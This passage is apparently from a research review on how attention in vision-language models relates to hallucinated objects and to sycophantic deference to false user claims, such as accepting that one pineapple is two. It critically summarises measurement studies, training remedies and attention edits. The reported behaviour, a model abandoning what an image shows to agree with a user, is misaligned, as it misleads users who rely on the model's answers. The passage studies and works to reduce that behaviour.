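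It isn't clear why the gap persists here when Wang and colleagues found none and Zohrabi and colleagues could largely explain theirs by position and repetition. All three studies used LLaVA-1.5-7B and COCO photographs, but they measured attention differently. Yang and colleagues added up attention over the whole image in all 32 layers, while Zohrabi and colleagues used 20 image tokens and 14 layers, and Wang and colleagues used eight layers. A difference could exist in only some layers.

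To keep position and wording constant, Yang and colleagues also took 180 correctly named objects and masked either the object or an equally large area elsewhere, without changing the description. In one head in layer 31, masking the object lowered attention to the image from 0.264 to 0.206 and raised attention to the opening token from 0.488 to 0.534. Less of the image matched the head's query, so the softmax gave more weight to the opening token, which acts as an attention sink. In a head in layer 15, attention to the image did not change, but attention to the object's name and the recent words rose by 0.122. Most of that increase came from the opening token.

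This is good evidence that a lack of visual support can lower attention to the image in some heads. But the causal direction is the reverse of the one in the attention hypothesis, because the lack of support causes the low attention. The result also does not show how models behave when they invent objects themselves, since the researchers supplied the description.

### How attention spreads over the image

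A model that names a real object should attend to the place where the object is. An invented object has no such place, so attention might spread more widely. Nguyen and colleagues measured this in four steps for each layer:

1. Average the attention over all heads and keep the 10% of patches with the most attention.
2. Join neighbouring patches into groups and discard very small groups, which may be sinks.
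3. Add up the attention in the remaining groups to get m.
4. Calculate how evenly attention spreads over the patches outside the top 10%, as an entropy Ĥ scaled from 0 to 1.

The dispersion score is then (1 − m) × Ĥ. In three models, a simple classifier that used only these scores detected invented objects with an F1 score of 0.73 to 0.77.

The score may reflect total attention to the image as well as dispersion. If m is a share of all attention, as the formula suggests, the score also rises when total attention to the image falls. In the researchers' tests with more flexible classifiers, dispersion alone reached an AUROC of 0.86 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 0.85 for summed attention to the image. The advantage was somewhat larger in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.93 compared with 0.88) and InternVL2.5-8B (0.90 compared with 0.86). In another of the study's comparisons, summed attention reached only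 0.75 in LLaVA, so its performance depends heavily on the set-up.

On yes/no questions about whether an object was present, summed attention did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.37. Nguyen and colleagues' full detector, which combines dispersion with how closely the object's vector matches those of the image patches, reached 0.75. The below-chance score doesn't establish that wrong answers came with more attention, because a trained detector can also fall below chance if it learns a pattern that doesn't hold for new items, and only 217 of the 3,556 answers were wrong. The score does show that a signal that works for descriptions may fail for short answers, which are closer to the format of most deference tests.

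Li and colleagues also found that attention spread more widely for invented objects. They measured spread with entropy, which falls when the image receives less total attention, and did not correct for this. Since invented objects clustered where the total was low, their higher entropy probably reflects wider spread. However, Li and colleagues pooled mentions from all positions, as they did for the total.

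They also measured how much the attention heads disagreed, using the KL divergence between each head's distribution over the image and the average of all heads. The more the heads disagreed, the less certain the model was of its next word, for real and invented objects alike. Disagreement may therefore be a sign of uncertainty in general.

### Attending to the right region and still answering wrongly

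The studies so far are about how attention behaves when an object is missing. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers questions whose answer is in the image, often as printed text in a document, receipt or street scene. People had drawn boxes around the evidence. The researchers labelled each image patch by whether it overlapped a box and used AUROC to score how well each layer's attention distinguished patches with evidence from the rest.

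The deeper layers attended much more to the evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the model answered wrongly. Liu and colleagues call this pattern "seeing but not believing". In one example, the model apparently based its answer on the common association between "Logitech" and "nano receiver", although its deeper layers attended to the correct region.

They then used the attention to edit the image. They chose the 10% of layers with the highest AUROC, which takes only about 100 labelled examples, and averaged their attention. They removed isolated peaks, smoothed the result and darkened the picture wherever attention was low:

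new pixel = (0.5 + 0.5e) × old pixel

Here e is the smoothed attention at that point. The table gives results for the models that used their own attention for this edit. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, averaged over four datasets.

| Model | AUROC, first half of layers | AUROC, second half | AUROC, chosen layers | Accuracy, original → edited image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
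| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.594 | 0.795 | 0.852 | 73.4 → 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.513 | 0.676 | 0.791 | 69.3 → 75.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.565 | 0.659 | 0.800 | 56.6 → 61.2 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.554 | 0.681 | 0.812 | 69.3 → 75.3 |

Highlighting raised accuracy by an average of 5.67 points across all eight models. Because of memory problems, the researchers used attention from Qwen2.5-VL for the four LLaVA and InternVL models, so those gains do not show that the models' own attention was on the evidence. The other four models, shown in the table, gained an average of 5.5 points, so the conclusion does not depend on the LLaVA and InternVL results. Simply telling the models to attend to the evidence made almost no difference.

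The gain suggests that the models could locate useful evidence but were not fully using it. It does not show that they had read the evidence correctly, since a model can attend to a line of small print and misread it. The comparison also does not show whether the evidence received less attention in wrong answers than in right ones, because it mainly compares attention to the evidence with attention to the rest of the image.

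### Answers about a blank image

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, separate noticing a problem with the image from acting on it. They replaced each image with a black one and applied three tests:

1. Does the model register that the image is missing? Statements such as "The image is completely black" must become at least about 4.5 times as likely per token.
2. Does the image matter to the answer? The KL divergence between the model's predictions with the real and the black image must exceed 1, measured where the predictions differ most.
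3. Does the model refuse to answer, or give an answer anyway?

Hong and Quan ran the tests on nine open models, using 1,000 questions for each. In 5.6% of the 9,000 cases, the model did not register the missing image. In 18.6% it did, but its predictions changed little. In 47.8% it passed both tests and refused to answer. In the remaining 28.1% it passed both but still gave the kind of answer the question called for, which they call visual sycophancy. These figures correct earlier versions of the study, which had counted many refusals as sycophancy.

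The 28.1% depends on the threshold in the second test, falling from 35.8% to 14.7% as the threshold rises from 0.5 to 2. Models also differ greatly: Pixtral-12B gave an answer in 72% of cases, while the two Qwen3-VL models refused in 93% to 98%. Larger models of the same generation did worse, with the rate rising from 25.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 40.1% for the 72-billion-parameter version.

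Despite the name, this is not deference in the sense used here, because no user made a false claim and a black image contains no evidence that could contradict one. The study also did not measure attention. It does show that a model's internal state can reflect a problem that is missing from its answer, but detecting that a picture is entirely black is far easier than detecting that it shows one pineapple rather than two.

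### What carries over to deference

When a model describes a photograph, only its own earlier words and what it learned in training compete with the image. A false claim in the prompt adds a specific wrong answer. Liu and colleagues' questions are the closest match to deference, because the image contains the evidence. Their results make it plausible that a model could attend to the single pineapple and still answer "two". *PVFH-Bench* found something similar. When models answered, they attended more to the real object under false premises than under the comparison prompts.

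Dispersed attention is less likely to be a useful sign of errors caused by misleading text. It works for invented objects because they have no place in the image, and the same is true when a user claims that there is a dog in a picture without one. But if the claim is about number or colour, the disputed object is in the image. For example, attention could be tightly focused on a pineapple whether the model answers "one" or "two" when asked how many there are.

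The position problem affects any study that compares attention at different points in longer replies. It doesn't affect Basavaraj and Chandel's AUROCs, because they always measured attention at the last token of the prompt. But repetition might affect those AUROCs, because an answer that follows a false caption repeats a word from the prompt, while an answer that follows the image usually introduces a new one. A study could test this by comparing answers that copy a false caption with answers that copy a true one. If copying alone lowers the image's share of attention, that share should be about the same in both.

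## Experiments that raise attention to the image or withhold the false text

Most of the evidence on false claims so far comes from recording attention rather than changing it. Sethuraman and colleagues call their measurements correlational and leave interventions such as knockout to future work. Other researchers have intervened by retraining models, editing their attention or withholding the false text.

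### Training models to resist false claims

The earliest experiment of this kind dates from 2024 and appears in *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the MM-SY benchmark. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 1,500 multiple-choice questions about photographs. After each answer, the user asked the model to choose a wrong option, in a tone that ranged from a gentle suggestion to a flat rejection of the answer. The model gave in 94.6% of the time.

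There were 150 questions of each type, and the rates for each type are multiples of 1/150, so they appear to cover every question. But the model answered only 84.7% of all questions correctly in the first turn. The researchers therefore probably wrote the correct first answer into every dialogue, so the model sometimes gave up an answer that it would not have chosen.

They tried three remedies. The simplest was an instruction to be confident and stand up for what is right. The second was fine-tuning, in which they mixed 1,000 new dialogues into about 664,000 ordinary training examples. In some of these dialogues the user is wrong and the model keeps its answer, and in others the user is right and the model changes it. The third was preference training on 10,000 such dialogues, using the loss:

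loss = −ln σ(β ln[P(right) / P₀(right)] − β ln[P(wrong) / P₀(wrong)])

P is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, P₀ is the original model's probability for it, σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the right answer gains probability relative to the wrong one.

The last column of the table is the correction rate minus deference. It shows how much more often a model accepts a right suggestion than a wrong one.

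| Model | Remedy | First-turn accuracy | Deference | Correction rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 84.7 | 94.6 | 98.6 | 4.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Instruction | 84.7 | 86.8 | 88.2 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 88.1 | 25.4 | 42.1 | 16.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Preference training | 84.3 | 5.4 | 1.7 | −3.7 |
| InternVL-1.5-26B | None | 93.2 | 90.6 | 98.6 | 8.0 |
| InternVL-1.5-26B | Instruction | 93.1 | 77.7 | 94.7 | 17.0 |
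| InternVL-1.5-26B | Fine-tuning | 92.1 | 18.2 | 19.2 | 1.0 |
| InternVL-1.5-26B | Preference training | 93.7 | 13.2 | 29.7 | 16.5 |

Preference training nearly eliminated LLaVA's deference to suggestions, but the model also stopped accepting corrections. Fine-tuning, by contrast, made LLaVA better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. In InternVL, the two methods had the opposite effects on this ability.

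Li and colleagues then measured attention in the three versions of LLaVA on 800 dialogues with a false claim. They divided the mean attention per image token by the mean attention per text token, the inverse of Wu and colleagues' index. This ratio was similar across the versions in the first 15 layers. In later layers it was higher in both trained versions than in the original, and highest in the preference-trained version. Li and colleagues conclude that too little attention to the image in the late layers leads to deference.

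That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The experiment compares models rather than prompts, and every dialogue contains a false claim, so the trained versions might attend more to the image in any conversation. The softmax could also produce the rise indirectly, because a model that learns to attend less to the user's words has more attention left for everything else. The preference-trained version fits this reading well, since it attended most to the image but accepted wrong suggestions slightly more often than right ones.

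### Training on examples that need the image

*Focusing Where Vision Matters*, whose training method raised both attention to the image and accuracy under misleading text, avoids one of these problems. The training examples contain no disagreement with a user, so they can't directly teach a model to ignore one. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* selects examples by their visual information gain:

visual information gain = loss without the image − loss with the image

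The loss is the average of −ln P over the tokens of the correct answer, and a heavily blurred picture replaces the missing image. For an answer that describes a white cat on the floor, the gain was 0.92 with the matching photograph, 0.41 with a photograph of a cat that wasn't white, and −0.52 with a photograph of a dog. For single tokens in LLaVA's training data, the gain was 6.08 for "black" and 0.01 for "of".

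The method keeps the 70% of examples with the highest gain. In those examples, it trains the model only on tokens whose gain reaches the same threshold. The table shows percentage accuracy on questions about photographs when the prompt contains a false description.

| Model | Ordinary training | Selective training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32.1 | 42.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 36.8 | 42.9 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 30.5 | 39.3 |

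Accuracy without a description hardly changed in LLaVA-1.5-7B (77.9% and 78.2%), so better vision alone doesn't explain the gain. The result is fairly good evidence that a model defers less to text when it learns to rely more on images. But a false description still lowered the selectively trained model's accuracy by 36 points. The study also didn't test true descriptions, which would show whether the model had become better at judging text or had discounted all of it.

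The attention measurements come from ordinary photographs without false text. They show that this kind of training raises attention to the image in general, which is the alternative explanation that Li and colleagues' comparison does not rule out.

### Raising the scores of image tokens

Li and colleagues also changed attention directly, without any training. Before the softmax, they raised the score e of every image token in the chosen layers:

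e′ = e + λ|e|

They left the scores of text tokens alone and set λ to 0.9 for LLaVA-1.5, 1.1 for InstructBLIP and 0.4 for BLIP-2. In the earlier example, the scores are 2 for the image token, 3 for the word "two" and 0 for "the". With λ = 0.9, the image token's score becomes 3.8 and its weight rises from 0.26 to 0.68. The weight of "two" falls from 0.71 to 0.31.

The formula does not favour the image tokens that matter most. A token with a score of −3 gains 2.7, while a token with a score of 2 gains 1.8. A visual sink with a high positive score also gains more than surrounding patches with lower positive scores.

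| Model | Layers changed | First-turn accuracy | Deference | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 84.7 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1–16 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 16–32 | 88.3 | 64.4 | 67.0 |
| InstructBLIP | None | 78.0 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 1–16 | 43.8 | 51.7 | 11.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 16–32 | 69.7 | 59.6 | 62.0 |
| BLIP-2 | None | 71.9 | 38.3 | 25.6 |
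| BLIP-2 | 1–16 | 62.9 | 33.9 | 22.9 |
| BLIP-2 | 16–32 | 71.5 | 34.3 | 24.5 |

In layers 1 to 16, the change reduced LLaVA's accuracy to 26.8%. This is about what guessing would give on four-option questions, so the drop in deference there means little.

The change to layers 16 to 32 is more interesting because LLaVA's first answers became slightly more accurate. Deference fell by 30 points, but the correction rate fell by 32. If the extra attention had helped the model check suggestions against the image, the model would have rejected more of the wrong ones and still accepted the right ones. Instead, the two rates fell almost equally, as one would expect if the model simply gave less weight to whatever the user said. Both rates also fell in InstructBLIP, by about nine points each.

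The edit makes this outcome likely, because raising the weights on the image must lower the weights on the user's words. A useful control would shift the same amount of attention away from the user's second message, but to the opening token instead of the image. If deference fell just as far, the extra attention to the image would not explain the drop.

One result does suggest better judgement. When Li and colleagues changed all the layers of BLIP-2, deference fell from 38.3% to 25.8% and the correction rate rose from 25.6% to 28.7%, but first-turn accuracy fell by ten points.

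The published version of the study adds a test in which the user points out a wrong answer without giving the right one, so a model can't succeed by copying the user. After the change to the late layers, the share of answers corrected rose from 3.0% to 10.3% for LLaVA and from 2.7% to 15.2% for InstructBLIP, but fell from 11.2% to 2.8% for BLIP-2. Li and colleagues interpret the two increases as a sign of greater helpfulness. However, a model that switched to one of the other three options at random would be right a third of the time, so the increases could come from switching more often rather than from reading the image better.

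Amplifying attention to the image also has mixed effects outside tests of deference to text. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* includes results for PAI, a similar method, on LLaVA-1.5-7B. PAI cut the share of descriptions with an invented object from 52.9% to 35.5%, but the error rate on another test of invented content rose from 71.3% to 72.3%.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), a study of text-only models, reports that just before the model's second answer, certain heads in the middle layers attend more to the user's disagreement and less to earlier context. Steering the outputs of those heads made the models reverse their answers less often. Similar heads in a vision-language model could make it defer to the user even if its attention to the image stayed the same.

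### Moving attention from text sinks to the image

Jiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) developed a more selective edit, GasEraser, in *Don't Deceive Me*. In their opening example, a user says that a photograph of one pineapple shows two. They tested the method on GaslightingBench, which has 1,287 multiple-choice questions in 20 categories, each with a misleading statement for the second turn. They required the model to choose an option again after that statement, because they had noticed that models resist false statements better when they can answer freely.

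GasEraser works in five steps:

1. Find the sinks among the image and text tokens by their unusually large values in particular dimensions, as Kang and colleagues did.
2. For each head and token position, calculate δ, the attention to the image, and ξ, the fraction of that attention that goes to visual sinks.
3. Select heads by comparing δ and ξ with two thresholds.
4. In the selected heads, reduce the weights on text sinks by 40%.
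5. Set the weights on visual sinks to zero and divide the attention taken from the text sinks among the other image tokens, in proportion to their existing weights.

Consider a head that gives 0.50 to the opening token, 0.05 to visual sinks, 0.25 to other image tokens and 0.20 to the question and the claim. GasEraser takes 0.20 from the opening token and raises the other image tokens to 0.45. The question and the claim keep their 0.20. (The new weights add up to only 0.95, because the published equations discard the attention taken from the visual sinks.)

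The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows how much of the accuracy lost to the false statement GasEraser restored.

| Model | Before the false statement | After it | After it, with GasEraser | Loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 63.3 | 24.7 | 43.3 | 48% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 65.9 | 19.8 | 35.6 | 34% |
| InternVL2-8B | 76.9 | 33.4 | 41.5 | 19% |

Jiao and colleagues report the first of these results as a 48.2% reduction in the "misguidance rate". This is their best result, and the benefit was much smaller in the strongest model. They did not measure how often the models accept a correct statement, so the reduction could have the same explanation as the fall in deference in Li and colleagues' experiment. First-turn accuracy is exactly the same with and without GasEraser in all three models, which suggests that Jiao and colleagues applied it only in the second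 turn. If so, the study doesn't show whether GasEraser harms ordinary answers.

### What GasEraser does and does not test

Step 1 chooses the sinks by the size of their values, whether or not they belong to the misleading statement. In LLaVA's language model, such values occur mainly at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The experiment therefore shows that moving attention from uninformative text to the image can change the answer. It does not test whether the words of the statement draw attention away from the image, although the paper describes the reallocated attention as captured by the statement.

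A variant of the method comes closer to that test because it takes attention from all text tokens, including the claim, instead of only from the sinks. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 37.5% with this variant, compared with 43.3% with the standard version. Taking attention from the claim therefore brought no obvious extra benefit, although the variant also takes attention from the question, the options and the model's own first answer.

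Jiao and colleagues also compared taking attention from text sinks with taking it from visual sinks. Taking it only from visual sinks raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 1.2 points and lowered LLaVA-1.6's by 5.2. They infer that the harm comes mainly from the text. A simpler explanation may be that text sinks usually hold far more attention, so there is more to move.

The rule for choosing heads is also unclear. The published condition is:

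δ ≤ ρ and ξ ≥ α

According to the text, the first inequality excludes heads that attend only to non-image information, and the second excludes heads that are likely to attend to sinks. As printed, both do the opposite: the first keeps heads with little attention to the image, and the second keeps heads that put a larger fraction of their image attention on visual sinks. Reversing both signs would match the description, but few heads would then be likely to qualify. With the LLaVA-1.5 thresholds (ρ = 0.6 and α = 0.005), a head would have to put at least 60% of its attention on the image and no more than 0.5% of that on sinks. Accuracy was only 24.9% when the method changed all heads, so the choice of heads matters a great deal. Without knowing which heads it changed, we can't say whether GasEraser strengthens heads that already attend to the image or alters heads that normally do something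 else.

A different prompt worked about as well as the edit. When Jiao and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 to judge whether the statement was correct or wrong, it was right 42.9% of the time without GasEraser and 45.4% with it. InternVL2 was right 70.6% of the time without GasEraser. These figures are not directly comparable with the multiple-choice results, because all the statements are false and a model that always answered "wrong" would score 100%.

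### Early layers or late layers

Li and colleagues got their best results by editing layers 16 to 32 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. When they edited the first 16 layers instead, the model's answers were no better than guesses. Jiao and colleagues, however, got their best results in those first 16 layers.

Both results are possible because the two edits differ. Li and colleagues raised the scores of all image tokens in every head, which also takes attention away from the question. In early layers, this could prevent the model from interpreting the question. GasEraser takes attention mainly from tokens that carry little information and leaves the question's attention weights unchanged. Its success in early layers also fits the knockout experiments by Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in which information moved from the image to the question tokens in the lower layers.

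The studies also use different benchmarks, and only Li and colleagues checked whether their edit damaged the first answers. Their finding that late layers work better may reflect which layers can tolerate a crude edit more than where deference arises. Together, the two studies are weak evidence that too little attention to the image in any particular part of the network causes deference.

### Heads that favour the image or the caption

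A third kind of edit changes a head's output without changing where it attends. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired photographs with captions that named a different object. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B either what the image showed or what the caption said, and multiplied the output of one attention head at the last position by ten. The table gives accuracy in per cent on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs of common objects.

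| Head strengthened | Asked about the image | Asked about the caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 86.0 |
| Image head (layer 19) | 96.3 | 55.0 |
| Caption head (layer 13) | 73.5 | 96.3 |
| Router head (layer 11) | 95.2 | 92.3 |

The image head and the caption head each favour the answer from their own source, even when the user asks about the other one. The router head favours whichever source the user asks about. On most of the other datasets it also improved answers about the image and had little effect on answers about the caption. The exception was a set of questions about bird colours, where accuracy on captions fell by about five points.

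This is good evidence that individual heads can influence which source a model follows. But strengthening the image alone is a poor remedy, because the image head raised the score on one task by 4.6 points and lowered it on the other by 31. A model that defers less to the text but still accepts corrections would need something more like the router head, which responds to what the user is asking for.

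Hua and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of four models. In the last layers, the classifiers were highly accurate at identifying the object in the image, the object in the caption and whether the two matched. In such clear cases, a model that names the wrong object still holds the information from the image. But multiplying a head's output by ten is a drastic change, and the study did not vary how much the heads attended to the image.

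### When the image has little influence to begin with

More attention to the image can help only if the model can extract the answer from it. In *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026) gave four models chest X-rays with mismatched reports and asked whether the image supported or contradicted the report. No model ever answered that the image contradicted the report, although many of the LLaVA models' answers did not follow the required format.

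They then changed InternVL2-8B's internal vectors while it answered. In one test, they added the average difference between its vectors for mismatched and matched pairs. The model never reported a contradiction, even at the highest strength, but its "inconclusive" answers rose from 8.5% to 16.9%. In another test, they swapped the vectors of the image tokens between matched and mismatched cases, which changed the model's internal signal of a mismatch by at most about 0.015.

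Attention to the image was slightly lower for mismatched pairs, with an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. Eldagla and colleagues interpret the results as uncertainty combined with reduced use of the image, and they describe the attention evidence as correlational. They did not check how well the models can read X-rays without a report. If the models can't tell a normal X-ray from an abnormal one, raising attention to the image would not help them contradict the report.

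### Describing the image before the text arrives

Developers of commercial models rarely let outsiders inspect or edit attention weights. But a researcher can still keep the false text away from the model while it reads the image. Lai and Huang, whose adversarial test pairs absurd pictures with false sentences, did this in two calls to the same model:

1. A "witness" receives the image and the question but not the text. It describes what it sees and states its confidence.
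2. An "arbiter" receives the question, the text and the witness's description, but not the image. Its instructions are to trust a confident description over text that contradicts it.

With this procedure, GPT-5.1's accuracy rose to 84.2%, from 7.9% when it was given the image and the text together. The share of its answers that adopted the false text fell from 92.0% to 8.4%.

Several controls help explain the gain. One also gives the witness the false text. Another scores the witness's description as the final answer. A third uses a single call that includes the text, but tells the model to answer for this specific image and warns that the text may be misleading. The table shows accuracy in per cent on 499 pictures with false text, except for the column without text.

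| Model | Image and text together | Image, no text | Witness alone | Together, with warning | Witness without text, then arbiter | Witness sees text, then arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9 | 26.3 | 49.7 | 50.5 | 84.2 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.7 | 56.3 | 54.9 | 80.8 | 86.4 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7 | 35.7 | 35.9 | 62.3 | 80.0 | 75.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3 | 8.6 | 39.7 | 71.3 | 79.9 | 71.7 |
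| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3 | 36.1 | 32.5 | 68.3 | 58.8 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8 | 56.2 | 48.3 | 76.0 | 68.0 | 64.5 |

Most of GPT-5.1's gain did not depend on hiding the text. Its accuracy was already 63.7% when the witness could read the false sentence, so withholding the sentence accounts for at most 20.5 of the 76.3 points. The true share may be smaller, because the two witnesses also get different instructions, and the one that sees the text is told to use it to identify objects if that helps. In the other models, withholding the text changed accuracy by between −5 and +8 points.

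The arbiter's instructions matter more. GPT-5.1 scored 11.8% when it made two calls without a rule for preferring the description. It scored 73.5% in a single call that required it to list the visual evidence and the text's claims separately, then report whether they conflicted.

The wording of the questions explains some of this. Many are about what is usual, such as which food people usually heat in a microwave, but the expected answer is what the strange picture shows (ice cream). "Leftovers" is a reasonable reply even if the model has read the picture correctly. The arbiter's instructions remove this ambiguity by specifying that the question is about the image, so some of the gain probably comes from a clearer task rather than less deference to the text. The ambiguity would also explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 8.6% when there was no text to defer to.

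### Why the best arrangement differs between models

Lai and Huang found that even a true description of the strange scene lowered accuracy by 8 to 14 points, compared with no text, in GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-Thinking. It raised accuracy by 21 points in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 2 to 4 points in the other two models. If text helps a model recognise an unusual object, withholding the text removes useful information along with the misleading claim.

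Qwen3-Instruct, for example, did best with the image and the text together. Its witness tended to describe images too generally, such as "grasshopper or katydid" for a cricket, and the arbiter, which never saw the picture, could not recover the detail. Kimi-K2.5 did best with the single-call warning. The two-call procedure raised the share of its answers that adopted the false text from 23.0% to 29.1%.

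Whether the two-call procedure helps also depends on the source of the text. On the 100 pictures for which another model wrote the false sentences, the procedure still raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 68% to 85%. But Gemini 2.5, Qwen3-Instruct and Kimi-K2.5 were 4 to 16 points more accurate when given the image and text together. Lai and Huang therefore recommend testing each model on a small sample of the text it will actually receive. The procedure also takes about one and a half times as long as a single call.

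### What this means for models with hidden attention

In the two-call procedure, the false text cannot affect the witness's attention to the image, because the witness's input does not include it. The VIPER prompt from *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) does not guarantee this, because the misleading words stay in the model's context.

A gain from withholding the text does not prove that attention was the problem. GPT-5.1 might attend to the right part of the image and still write a description that agrees with the text. Lai and Huang did not measure attention, and they mention a shift away from the image only as a possible explanation.

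The comparison can still show roughly where the text causes errors. If a model's final answers improve when the witness isn't shown the text, as GPT-5.1's did, the text probably distorts the description itself. If they barely change, as with Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-Thinking, the text probably leaves the description intact and affects the model's choice of answer instead. A more direct test would score the descriptions each model writes with and without the false text in view, before any arbiter uses them. Lai and Huang scored only the descriptions written without it.
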